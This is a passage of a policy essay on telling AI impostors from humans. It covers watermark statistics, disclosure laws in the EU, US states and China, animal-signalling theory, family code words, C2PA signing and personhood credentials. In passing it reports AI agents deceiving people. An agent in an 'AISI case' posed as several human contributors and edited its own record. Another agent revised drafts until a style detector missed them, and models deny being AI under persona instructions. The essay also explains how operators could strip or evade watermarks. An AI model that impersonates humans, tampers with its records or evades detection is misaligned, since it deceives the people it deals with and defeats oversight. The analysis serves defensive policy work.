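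Honest users can end up in the same position without any forger. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objected that Claude's mark reaches text Claude has only proofread, which the EU rule exempts. Anthropic answers that only the corrections can carry the mark, and that there may be too few of them to register. This is more reassuring for someone who wants a few commas fixed than for someone writing in a second language who asks Claude to smooth every sentence, since Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

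### What a missing mark tells a receiver

CREATe, a university research centre for copyright, argues that text watermarks will include too much text and miss too much, even when nobody is trying to evade them. We can calculate how much these errors reduce the watermarks' value to a receiver.

Suppose a fifth of strangers are impostors, a fifth of impostors' texts carry a watermark, and the detector catches 80% of marked texts. It then finds a mark in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of impostors' texts and finds nothing in the other 84%. If its false positive rate is 1%, it finds nothing in 99% of humans' texts. The chance that a stranger without a detected mark is an impostor is

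(0.2 × 0.84) / (0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 17.5%

The check has lowered suspicion from 20% to 17.5%. With the stakes used earlier and no other evidence, a receiver should stop trusting strangers when suspicion reaches one in six (about 16.7%), so 17.5% is still too high.

Even a detector that caught every marked text would lower the figure only to 16.8%. If every impostor's text carried a mark and the detector still caught 80% of them, the figure would fall to 4.8%. So the value of a missing mark as evidence depends mostly on how many impostors use marked models, which neither the receiver nor the detector's owner can observe.

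Finding a mark is more informative in this example, because it raises the chance that the stranger is an impostor from 20% to 80%. But that assumes real people never use AI to write their messages. If 40% of them write with a marked model, the detector finds a mark in about 33% of humans' texts and still in only 16% of impostors'. Finding a mark then lowers the chance that the stranger is an impostor from 20% to 11%, so it should make the receiver *less* suspicious.

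The 40% is invented, and the real share is surely lower on many sites. But the example shows that a platform that treats every marked message as a sign of deception will mostly punish honest people if they leave the mark in and impostors avoid it.

### Who would keep a mark that harms them

Natural selection removes traits that harm their bearers, and a mark that gives a mimic away seriously harms the mimic. Selection can also act against AI watermarks in two ways. Companies that mark their models' text may lose customers to companies that don't, and operators who want to deceive can switch to an unmarked model even if every large company keeps its mark.

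In April 2023, OpenAI commissioned a survey in which people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to Willison (2024). But when OpenAI surveyed its own users that month, nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, and 69% expected false accusations. Many people may want other people's AI text marked but not their own. Willison concluded that a watermark would put a company at a disadvantage without stopping determined cheats, who could use another model.

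OpenAI's later decisions fit this reading. It held its watermark back for years, and when the law required one, it turned textGrain on by default only in the EU. Anthropic's experience also fits, since some Claude users cancelled their subscriptions because of the watermark.

Google seems to have been marking Gemini's text before the EU rule applied, as Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) points out, but it met far less anger than Anthropic did. The most likely explanation is that few users knew or cared. A mark that nobody checks does little harm to the people whose text carries it, so they have little reason to oppose it. We should therefore expect watermarks to last where the law requires them or where those people don't mind them.

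Many honest users don't mind watermarks, because they lose nothing if a chatbot's recipe or report summary carries one. Scammers have a strong reason to avoid them, at least once platforms start closing accounts that send marked messages. Techdirt makes a similar argument about the burden of watermarking, which it expects to fall most heavily on people who use AI properly.

For now, though, much of the text impostors send may carry watermarks, because almost none of the recipients can read them. Crude hoverflies similarly persist where receivers are lenient. Opening the detectors to everyone would help receivers, but it would also let operators test their messages before sending them. An operator could then do what Maier and colleagues' AI agent did with a style detector, revising drafts until the detector stopped recognising them. Keeping the detectors closed protects the mark but makes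 it useless to most of the people an impostor contacts.

A company could test the prediction by running its detector on messages from scam networks that investigators have exposed and on ordinary AI text from the same months, then comparing the share of marked messages in each. If the prediction is right, the gap should widen after platforms begin to act on the marks.

### Why marks are still worth having

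Watermarks make deception somewhat more expensive. An operator who wants to avoid them has to run an open-weight model, find a company that doesn't watermark its text, or pay for a second model to rewrite every message. In the entry-cost model, making each attempt five times as expensive let receivers who were good at telling agents from humans accept far more humans. Rewriting a short message is unlikely to add that much to the cost, so the benefit in practice is probably much smaller. It would be greater against operators who need the best models, if every maker of those models watermarked its text.

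Watermarks should work better against impersonation that no human planned. In the AISI case, no human planned the deception, so no human had a reason to choose an unmarked model. The agent ran on Mythos 5, whose text now carries Anthropic's watermark. The maintainer could not have used the detector, and the code itself might have given little evidence. But a code-hosting platform with access to the detector could have checked the fake contributors' messages and found that one company's model had probably written for all of them. The agent could still have hidden this by rewriting its messages with another model, much as it edited its own record in July, but it would first have had to think of doing so.

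The strongest use is against operations that send a great many messages, because an investigator can add up evidence that is far too weak in any one of them. Suppose each message has 20 words that the detector can check, and 12 are favoured. One message scores only 0.9. Fifty messages from the same account contain 600 favoured words out of 1,000, which gives

z = (600 − 500) / √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 6.3

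If the operator changes a quarter of the words at random, the score for 50 messages falls to 1.5, but 400 edited messages together still score 4.2. Each copied phrase must count only once, because otherwise a single chance match would raise the score every time the phrase appeared.

Pooling marks is also safer than pooling tells for people whose natural style resembles an AI's. The numbers a key assigns are almost unrelated to a person's style, so a human's chance matches in one message should mostly cancel out over hundreds of messages.

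Neither company's mark identifies a user, so a detector can lead investigators only to the company whose model wrote the messages. That company could then search its own records for the account behind them, much as OpenAI and Anthropic already do when they ban scam networks. This comes too late to help a person wondering about a single message, for whom an open statement that the sender is an AI would be far more useful.

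## Duties to disclose: when an honest label survives

The simplest way to learn that a stranger is an AI is to be told by the AI or the company behind it. A disclosure is a statement to a person that they are dealing with an AI or with AI-made content. Unlike a watermark, it needs no key or detector, but it is very easy to leave out. Biologists have long asked why animals' signals stay honest when lying looks easy. Their answer suggests that disclosure will work for companies that authorities can identify and fine, but not for the impostors people most need to recognise.

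### What keeps a signal honest

Some signals are honest because nobody gains from a lie. A honeybee dances to show its sisters where flowers are, and the whole hive loses if it misleads them. The harder cases are those where the sender would gain from deceiving the receiver.

In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals like the peacock's tail are honest because they are wasteful. A peacock with an enormous tail has shown that he can survive despite it, which a weaker bird could not. Many biologists doubted this "handicap principle" until 1990, when Alan Grafen published mathematical models in which signals that handicapped the signaller stayed honest. Much of the field then concluded that honest signals have to be handicaps.

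That conclusion was too strong. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) explains that later models showed a signaller can lose little by signalling honestly, as long as it would lose a lot by cheating. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) states the correction in its title.

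Let g be what a sender gains if the receiver believes the signal, h what the signal costs an honest sender, and f what it costs a faker. The signal separates the two when

h < g < f

With g = 10, h = 0 and f = 12, honest senders lose nothing by signalling, and fakers don't signal because they would lose more than they gain. With g = 10, h = 8 and f = 9, signalling is a heavy burden for every sender, but fakers still benefit overall, so the receiver learns nothing from the signal. Whether the signal is informative depends on the difference between h and f.

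*Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* shows the same thing in a computer model of microbes. Cells that cooperate give off a basic signal without losing fitness, while liars lose fitness by producing it. Liars appeared only when signalling and responding both reduced fitness very little, and even then they were extremely rare.

Other animals can also impose the extra penalty on fakers. Female *Polistes dominula* paper wasps have black marks on their faces. Wasps with more broken-up marks are better fighters, and rivals avoid them, according to *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps*. Making a little black pigment takes almost no resources, so a weak wasp could presumably grow the face of a strong one. In 2004 Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale painted wasps' faces so that the marks no longer matched their fighting ability. Rivals attacked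 these wasps more than wasps that were painted without changing their pattern. Tibbetts and Amanda Izzo later found that a mismatch between a wasp's face and its behaviour provoked the attacks.

*Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* presents a model, inspired by these wasps, of how punishment keeps signals reliable. Punishment may only partly explain the wasps' own signals. Their marks vary a lot between populations, and wasps with parasites have less broken-up patterns, so a wasp's condition as it develops probably matters too.

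The wasps have a big advantage over people online because a rival can test a wasp's claim by fighting it, and the fight itself punishes a bluff. Someone who chats with an impostor may never find out, and usually couldn't do anything to its operator if they did.

### The lie is in leaving the label off

Few senders gain by falsely claiming to be an AI, apart from a few start-ups that sell human labour as software. "I am an AI" is therefore nearly always true, and a receiver can believe it. A missing label is less reliable, because once people expect AIs to identify themselves, an impostor can suggest that it is human by saying nothing. Silence takes no effort for humans or impostors, so h and f are both zero unless somebody punishes the impostor.

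If only the operators of harmless AIs obey a labelling law, an unlabelled stranger becomes more likely to be human but also more likely to be a scammer's AI. Suppose that before the law, 100 unlabelled strangers include 60 humans, 20 harmless AIs and 20 AIs run by scammers. Once all the harmless AIs are labelled, 80 strangers remain unlabelled. Of these, 75% are human, up from 60%, and 25% are scammers' AIs, up from 20%. A receiver who notices only the first change will trust unlabelled strangers too much.

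### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It places two separate duties on the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, and must give its output a machine-readable mark such as a watermark.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an AI system must disclose what it is no later than the start of the first interaction, and also whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused about it. A hidden mark, a line in the terms of service, or a vague word like "assistant" does not count as disclosure. Providers can skip the notice if the exchange is obviously artificial, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt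 left".

The guidelines go further for AI agents, which must disclose both that they are AIs and whom they are acting for. If a provider can't predict when its agent will meet a person, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet one. Under this rule, an agent like the one in the AISI case should have told the software maintainer that it was an AI. The code it submitted would not have needed a mark, because source code is exempt from the marking duty, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Other exemptions let police use undercover AI agents where the law authorises them, and let researchers test whether people can tell an AI's voice from a human's.

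Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use AI systems, must also visibly label deepfakes. They must do the same for AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Deepfakes in obviously satirical or artistic works need only a less intrusive label.

The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the law differently. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code that gives companies an approved way to mark and label content. The code doesn't cover how an AI should announce itself in conversation, so companies must work that out themselves.

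Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* notes that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed several other parts of the Act but kept the August date for Article 50. The only exception gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add marks. These providers still had to start telling people in August that they were dealing with an AI.

### American and Chinese rules

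California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote. It would not cover a bot used to impersonate a human in order to make friends or get a maintainer to accept code.

Twelve states have since passed laws on companion chatbots, which keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve require providers to disclose clearly that the user is talking to an AI. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Washington's law goes furthest because it requires providers to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states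 require this only when the user is a child.

In October 2026, New York added a stricter law that takes effect on 1 January. It bans a chatbot from presenting itself as human, as living or as having human feelings when the user is under 18 or the company hasn't checked their age (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*). The ban therefore also protects adults whose age hasn't been checked.

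China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover the most steps between generating content and viewing it. AI services must add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn viewers about content that is, or may be, AI-made. Users must declare AI content they post. The measures also forbid removing or forging labels.

| Rule | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | Maximum penalty |
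|---|---|---|---|
| EU, telling people | Providers | An AI system deals directly with a person | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
| EU, marking content | Providers | A system generates text, images, sound or video | Same |
| EU, visible labels | Deployers | Deepfakes; unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest | Same |
| California, 2019 | Anyone using a bot online | Intent to deceive in order to sell or to influence a vote | None in the law itself; $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law |
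| Twelve states, companion chatbots | Providers | Start of a chat, long chats or likely confusion, depending on the state | Varies; $15,000 a day in New York, while injured users in California can claim at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York, October 2026 | Chatbot companies | User under 18 or of unchecked age | $25,000 per violation |
| China, 2025 | AI services, platforms and users who post | Making or spreading AI content | Set by other laws |

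The American companion laws mostly apply where people are least likely to mistake software for a human at the outset. Someone who downloads a companion app generally knows that the companion is software, though they may lose sight of this after months of conversation. All of the twelve laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots used for business purposes or other narrow functions. A person who gets an unexpected message from a stranger needs a label more than a companion app user does, but is less likely to get one.

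### Do AI models admit what they are?

If AI models always answered truthfully, a receiver could identify one by asking whether it is an AI. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3. They used 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 sets of instructions, and repeated each combination ten times. An answer counted as disclosure only if the model clearly said it was an AI, so evasive answers counted as failures.

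When the instructions only told the model to be a helpful assistant, most models disclosed that they were AI nearly every time. When the instructions gave it a persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, most disclosed less than half the time, even though nobody had told them to hide anything. When the instructions forbade the model to say it was an AI, every model disclosed in fewer than 1.5% of its written answers. Adding a line that told the model always to disclose when asked raised this rate, but it stayed below 25%.

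We can work out what a denial is worth to a receiver who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a stranger is an AI. If the stranger says "I'm human", and AIs under orders to hide admit the truth 1.5% of the time, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.985) / (0.2 × 0.985 + 0.8) = 19.8%

If the AI merely has a persona and would admit to being an AI half the time when asked, a denial lowers the chance that the respondent is an AI to 11%. Asking therefore helps detect AIs that nobody intended as impostors, but it is nearly useless against intended impostors, such as the survey-taking agent that always typed 17 to pass as human.

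The models in this test are old, and each conversation lasted only one turn, so current models may do better or worse. Gausen and colleagues want developers to train disclosure into the model itself, and argue that the people who deploy it then couldn't remove it. That seems too optimistic, because an operator who passes messages between the model and the victim can use a second program to replace any disclosure with a denial. Trained-in disclosure would still stop lazy impostors. It would also make a customer-service bot tell the truth when a company has given it a human name without thinking about what it will say if a customer asks whether it is human.

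### Campaign ads and platforms

The 2026 US midterm elections were a large test of voluntary and legally required labels. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, backed by more than $137 million in spending. Over 70% had no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

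The true share of AI ads without a label is probably higher. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) found AI ads partly by searching for disclaimers, which makes labelled ads easier to find than unlabelled ones. In that earlier count of 164 ads, the 69% with no disclaimer accounted for 78% of the spending. That works out to an average of about $550,000 per unlabelled ad and $350,000 per labelled one.

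Many of these campaigns broke no law. There is no federal disclosure requirement, and only 30 states have one, as Gil (2026) notes in *$137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Ads Ahead of Midterms*. Some ads used AI only for stock footage such as a handshake, while nearly half showed real politicians doing or saying things they hadn't. The 70% figure therefore measures how often voters went without a label, not how often campaigns cheated.

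Even where a disclosure law applies, a campaign can dispute it. In August the New York State Democratic Party complained to the state's Board of Elections about Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, whose campaign had reportedly posted at least 22 AI-generated ads since April. The campaign answered that satirical ads need no disclosure. A dispute like this can easily outlast an election, and a penalty imposed afterward comes too late to inform voters.

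The 43% in a poll reported by Rafferty (2026), *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*, counts voters who say they were fooled. It leaves out anyone who was fooled and never found out, and may include people who wrongly suspect a real ad.

Platforms did little better in two tests from late 2025, before the EU rules applied. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video, labelled as such in its file, to eight social networks. Only YouTube told viewers, in a description they had to click to open. The publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on several large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30%. The makers of the content had often marked it, but a mark doesn't help viewers if the platform ignores or deletes it.

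### What labels do to the people who see them

An honest label can put its sender at a large disadvantage. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues had chatbots or human staff phone more than 6,200 customers of a financial company with a sales offer. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as skilled staff, and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the same chatbot said at the start that it was a bot, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers were curter with it and thought it knew less.

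A label seems to matter much less once somebody has read the message. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments for various policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the arguments, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The arguments moved people's opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

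These results fit together if a label mainly changes whether people are willing to engage. A customer can hang up on a sales call, whereas participants in a paid study read what the researchers give them. The experiments also differ in subject, country and year, so other explanations are possible. If this one is right, a label would protect people better from an AI that needs a long relationship with them, as in a dating scam, than from a 30-second campaign ad. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, similarly told Rogelberg that false claims in an ad may influence voters who know that AI made it.

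People who use AI as a tool also lose trust by disclosing it, as Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found in 13 experiments reported in 2025. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use. A professional who thinks only about their reputation should therefore disclose if exposure is likely enough. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, hiding AI use is better for their reputation whenever the chance of exposure is below one half, and at present it is usually far below that.

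Labeling some content can also make unlabeled content seem more trustworthy than it is. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when they put warnings on some false news headlines, people became more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. They called this the implied truth effect. Their warnings were about falsehood rather than AI, so the effect may differ in size for AI labels, but the mechanism should be the same. As AI labels become more familiar, an impostor gains more by not having one.

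Labelling therefore puts honest users of AI at a disadvantage, while impostors benefit from other people's labels. In the terms used for animal signals, the disadvantage to honest signallers (h) is high and the penalty for faking (f) is zero, the reverse of what keeps a signal honest. A law can correct this only by raising f.

### When deception stops paying

Let q be the chance that an operator who hides an AI gets caught and has to pay, F the penalty, and g what the operator gains by hiding it. Deception stops paying when

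q · F > g

Suppose a shop's sales bot earns $10 per chat if it passes as human, and disclosure would cut that by 80%, so hiding the bot gains $8 per chat. At California's penalty of $2,500 per violation, the shop should disclose if it expects to be fined for more than about one in 312 hidden chats. Enforcement at that rate is quite achievable, because the shop has a name, an address and chat logs, and a single annoyed employee could report thousands of violations at once.

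Now suppose a scammer takes $5,000 from each victim, all of which a label would have prevented. One victim in five realises that an AI was involved, one in five of those reports it, and the authorities manage to identify the operator and collect a fine in one reported case in 50. Then

q = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0008

A fine of $25,000 amounts to an expected penalty of $20 per victim. To deter the scammer, the fine would have to exceed $6 million. The inputs are invented, but they show why raising the fine helps so little when each step towards collecting it is unlikely. The scammer is also already committing fraud, and somebody who isn't afraid of prison will hardly worry about an additional fine for a missing label.

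The EU's penalties deter large firms more than small ones. For large firms, the maximum fine is a fixed sum or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million, so if hiding its AI gains it €3 million, a 1% chance of the full fine is enough to cancel the gain. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. A dating studio with a turnover of €2 million could therefore face at most €60,000 per fine. If hiding its AI profiles were worth €500,000 a year, it would still profit even if it were certain to be fined once. The disclosure rule alone would be a modest business expense, although regulators could fine the studio again and consumer-protection law could add further penalties.

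Penalties also make a wrong accusation more harmful. Before punishing someone for omitting a label, an authority has to prove that the sender was an AI, and it often can't do this from the text alone. Company records and payment trails are better evidence, but they too are much easier to get from a registered business than from an anonymous account.

### Who can be reached

Penalties still seem to be rare. Article 50 has applied for only four months, and most of the state laws haven't taken effect. The best-known American case came under older law. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. The fine was for faking the number the calls came from, though, and a jury later acquitted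 him of the state's criminal charges. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

The phone company is the more encouraging part of that case because, although it had not made the fake or chosen the victims, it was easy to find, had money and wanted to stay in business. A handful of model makers, phone carriers, app stores and social networks are in a similar position, and most impostors depend on at least one of them. Punishing these intermediaries is closer to the wasps' arrangement than chasing each scammer, because an intermediary is present when the false signal passes and can act at once.

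EU law uses this only in part. Platforms that only host other people's AI content are not deployers under the Act, and the European Commission just encourages them to preserve labels and help users detect AI content. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are also exempt from deployers' duties, even if they post deepfakes on social media. Providers of finished AI systems are covered even if the systems are open-source, but someone who publishes only a model for others to build on is not. Whoever turns that model into a working chatbot becomes the provider and takes on the duty to disclose, even if that person is a scammer.

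People can also label themselves. One of the ads by James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, ended with the words "Made by humans. Not AI", according to Gil. An impostor could use those words just as easily. They are believable from Talarico because he was a well-known candidate whose opponents would have been eager to prove them false. The same words from an unknown account wouldn't be believable unless it could back them with something an impostor can't copy.

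## Proving who is human and whose agent is calling

Labels and watermarks mark the imitator. Another strategy is to mark the people being imitated, so that receivers can trust whoever carries the mark and doubt whoever doesn't. This needs no cooperation from impostors or the companies that make their models. Cryptography can make such marks very hard to forge, but it is much less effective at stopping someone from lending a genuine mark to an AI.

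### A password learned in the egg

The superb fairy-wren, a small Australian songbird, raises its chicks in a domed nest so dark that the parents can hardly see them. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo lays an egg there that looks much like the wren's own, and the cuckoo chick throws the wren's chicks out. In 2012 Diane Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues reported that the parents can recognise the intruder by ear.

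*Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* (Yong, 2012) describes a study in which researchers recorded sound at 15 fairy wren nests. In the last days before hatching, the mother sang a two-second trill to her eggs about once every four minutes. After hatching, her chicks' begging calls included one note from that trill, and the note differed a lot between broods. To find out whether chicks inherit the note or learn it, the researchers swapped eggs between nests. The swapped chicks begged with their foster mother's note, so they must have learned it inside the egg. Chicks also matched the note more closely if the mother had sung more often.

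Cuckoo chicks don't produce the note, probably because they don't hear it for long enough. The University of Pennsylvania's *Forging a New Link* reports that wren embryos have five days to learn it and cuckoo embryos have two. The parents fed cuckoo chicks less, gave more alarm calls and often abandoned the nest.

A cuckoo can match an egg signature by luck, but it needs time in the nest to match this note. The protection is still only partial. In an earlier study (2003), Naomi Langmore found that fairy-wrens abandoned just 40% of the nests that held a lone cuckoo chick. Cuckoos might also evolve to learn faster.

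Another weakness is that a foster chick in the egg swaps gives the right note although it is unrelated to the mother. The note therefore shows only that a chick was in the nest while she sang. In nature that is nearly always enough, because eggs stay in the nest where they were laid.

### Why a nearly right copy should fail

Sherratt and Franks (2005), in *Do unprofitable prey evolve traits that profitable prey find difficult to exploit?*, used a signal detection model to study why bad-tasting prey are so often brightly coloured. The usual explanation is that predators learn to avoid bright prey more easily than dull prey. In their model, bright colours also help because edible prey can't easily copy them in small steps. An edible insect is safe only if it is a close copy. A dull one that becomes slightly brighter is easier for birds to see but doesn't yet look like anything they avoid, so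 they eat it.

In *The evolution of warning signals as reliable indicators of prey defence*, Sherratt and Beatty had people hunt computer-generated prey that evolved in response. When defended and undefended prey looked alike in their dull forms but not in their bright ones, the defended prey became bright and the undefended prey stayed dull. Using a later model, described in *Warning signals evolve to disengage Batesian mimics*, Franks, Ruxton and Sherratt (2009) found that defended prey could also set themselves apart with inconspicuous marks, particularly when their appearance could vary in many ways.

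Writing style is a poor mark by this standard, because an AI that imitates human style slightly better fools a few more people, and developers can keep improving it. A digital signature has, in an extreme form, the property that the bad-tasting prey needed. The signer generates two linked numbers, called keys, and keeps one private. Software calculates the signature from the private key and the message, and anyone with the other key, which is public, can check it. A forgery with one wrong digit fails as completely as a random guess, so failed attempts don't show a forger how to improve.

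### Secrets between people who know each other

The simplest human version of the wren's note is a family code word. Relatives agree on it in person and ask for it when somebody who sounds like one of them phones for money. A caller who cloned the voice from a recording still won't know the word, because it isn't in the recording. If the family picks two words at random from a list of 2,000, a single guess has a one in four million chance of being right.

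A pet's name or a shared memory is a poor choice of code word, because an impostor might find it in old messages. A code word also stops being secret once someone says it to an impostor. A caller could ask the grandmother for it "to be safe" and then use it on the grandfather. Hanging up and phoning the relative's usual number avoids this, unless the impostor has also taken over the relative's phone.

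Computers can check a shared secret without sending it. One phone sends a random number, and the other combines it with the secret and returns the result. The next call uses a different number, so a recorded answer won't work again.

Shared secrets are no use between strangers, and 1,000 people would need 499,500 of them, one for every pair. With digital signatures, each person needs only one private key and its matching public key. But a signature from a stranger shows only that the sender holds a certain private key, so somebody the receiver trusts has to vouch for whose key it is.

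### Signed photographs and files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the main standard for signing media. A camera or program calculates a short fingerprint of the file, adds details such as the time and the tool used, and signs the record. Anyone who opens the file can recalculate the fingerprint, which won't match the signed one if somebody has changed the file since.

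AI companies use the same standard to mark AI-made files. Anthropic attaches these signed records to images and other supported files that Claude creates. Unlike its text watermark detector, its tool for checking these records is free and public. Re-saving the file, converting it or taking a screenshot can remove the record.

Removing the record is less of a problem when it marks an original photograph. A deceiver gains by stripping an AI label, but a photographer who wants to be believed has good reason to keep the camera's signature. Social networks can still delete the signature, as several did with AI labels in the 2025 tests. And as long as most genuine photographs have no signature, viewers can't conclude much from a missing one.

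The signature shows which device or program produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the picture matches its caption. A camera that signs every photograph it takes will sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated image.

### A credential for being a person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way for strangers to prove that they are human without saying who they are. Its 32 contributors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations. At the time, AI could not pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography, and the proposal relies on both limits. The cryptography may not stay safe, so an issuer must be able to replace a weak method and reissue its credentials quickly.

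Suppose Maria wants to join a discussion site that limits each person to one account. She first enrols with an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer checks that she is a real person, for example by looking at her passport, and that it hasn't given her a credential before. Her phone then stores the credential, which includes a secret number.

When Maria joins the site, her phone combines the secret number with the site's name to produce a pseudonym. She gets the same pseudonym every time she uses that site and an unrelated one on every other site. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. If Maria tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same pseudonym, and the site rejects it as a duplicate.

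The site never learns the user's name, and the issuer never learns that she joined the site. Adler and colleagues require this to hold even if the site and the issuer share all their records. They also want credentials to expire or need renewal, so that a stolen one doesn't work indefinitely.

Each issuer limits a person to one credential, but Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single one has too much control. If a site accepts three issuers, Maria can open three accounts. Three accounts per person is still a tight limit compared with 2017, when bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation.

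In the AISI case, a rule limiting each credential to one account would have forced the agent to find a separate human for each fake contributor. The agent could still have used one account if its operator had lent it a credential.

### Who has one now

World ID is the closest large-scale match to the proposal. The company behind it, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises to check that nobody enrols twice. In April 2025 the company said about 12 million people had enrolled. Even if that number has since grown several times over, a site that admitted only World ID holders would turn away nearly everyone. Some governments restricted the project's data collection, saying it broke local law, though Adler and colleagues note that some later lifted the restrictions. They also warn that when an issuer has ties to a cryptocurrency, as World ID does, its financial interests can get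 mixed up with its users' interests.

EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds official documents and can prove a single fact, such as the holder's age. The deadline is still weeks away, so there is little experience of how people will use it. Many of the wallet's uses reveal the holder's legal identity, so it is not automatically a personhood credential. But a state that has already checked who its residents are could add an anonymous proof of personhood fairly easily, and Adler and colleagues suggest starting from existing documents such as digital driving licences. They mention British Columbia, Canada, as having a particularly relevant system.

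### Lending, selling and stealing

A personhood credential proves that a person enrolled, but an AI may be the one typing. Like the foster chick with the right note, an AI can hold a genuine credential that someone else earned. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of someone who opens a verified dating account and hands it to an AI to run a romance scam.

They also expect "authentication farms" wherever a site lets one credential verify any number of accounts. These would be businesses in which people verify account after account and pass each one to a bot. Similarly, bots already send CAPTCHAs to human workers, who solve them for a fraction of a cent each.

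Requiring a fingerprint or face scan at every login would make credential theft harder, but it would do little to stop owners from lending their credentials to an AI. The owner could scan a finger and let the AI write the messages, and no credential can show who wrote them.

Limits still help, because they force an operator to keep finding new credentials. If an operator rents a credential for R dollars and can use it to contact N strangers before reaching the limit or being suspended, each attempt costs R/N dollars more. Suppose a credential rents for $50, and the operator previously spent 10 cents per attempt and earns $100 per success. If a channel admits only people with credentials, the entry-cost model gives the following results.

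| Strangers each credential can contact | Cost per attempt | Humans accepted, d′ = 2 | Humans accepted, d′ = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credentials needed | $0.10 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | $0.15 | 17% | 0.3% |
| 100 | $0.60 | 30% | 1% |
| 10 | $5.10 | 64% | 9% |

The prices are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Even an unforgeable credential achieves almost nothing if its limit is loose. With a limit of ten, receivers who discriminate well can accept most humans again, and impostors fall from 93% of strangers to about 42%. Receivers who discriminate badly still reject nearly everyone, so they need other evidence too.

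Tight limits also restrict honest people. A freelancer might easily write to more than ten potential clients in a month. A platform could limit only first messages to strangers and allow unlimited messages to anyone who replies, but this would also help scammers.

The price of renting a credential depends on what its owner could lose. If sites suspend credentials for fraud, someone who lends theirs may be locked out of services they use themselves, and will want payment for that risk. The more places accept a credential, the more the owner loses if it is suspended. But wide acceptance also makes it more valuable to steal, and the victim is the one suspended if the thief uses it for fraud. People who use few online services and need money badly might still lend theirs cheaply.

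Strong privacy makes lending harder to notice. Because no one can link Maria's pseudonyms, no one can see that her credential is in use on 30 sites at once. A limit of ten strangers per site would then allow 300 in total, which puts the operator near the top of the table instead of the bottom. A limit shared across sites would fix this, but the sites would have to agree on it and build it without being able to track her.

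### Privacy, exclusion and power

One objection to personhood credentials is that proving personhood will turn into proving identity. Adler and colleagues reply that the likely alternative is worse, because platforms overrun by AI may demand passports, when a personhood credential may be enough and gives them less information. Selfie ID checks are also becoming easier for AI to fake.

This is a good argument for the design, but ordinary users can't inspect the cryptography. People in an authoritarian state may stop speaking freely if they merely suspect that the issuer can trace them. Sites can still recognise visitors in other ways, such as by their browser details. A fraudulent site could also ask people to upload a passport to "renew" their credential, which would be aggressive mimicry of the safeguard.

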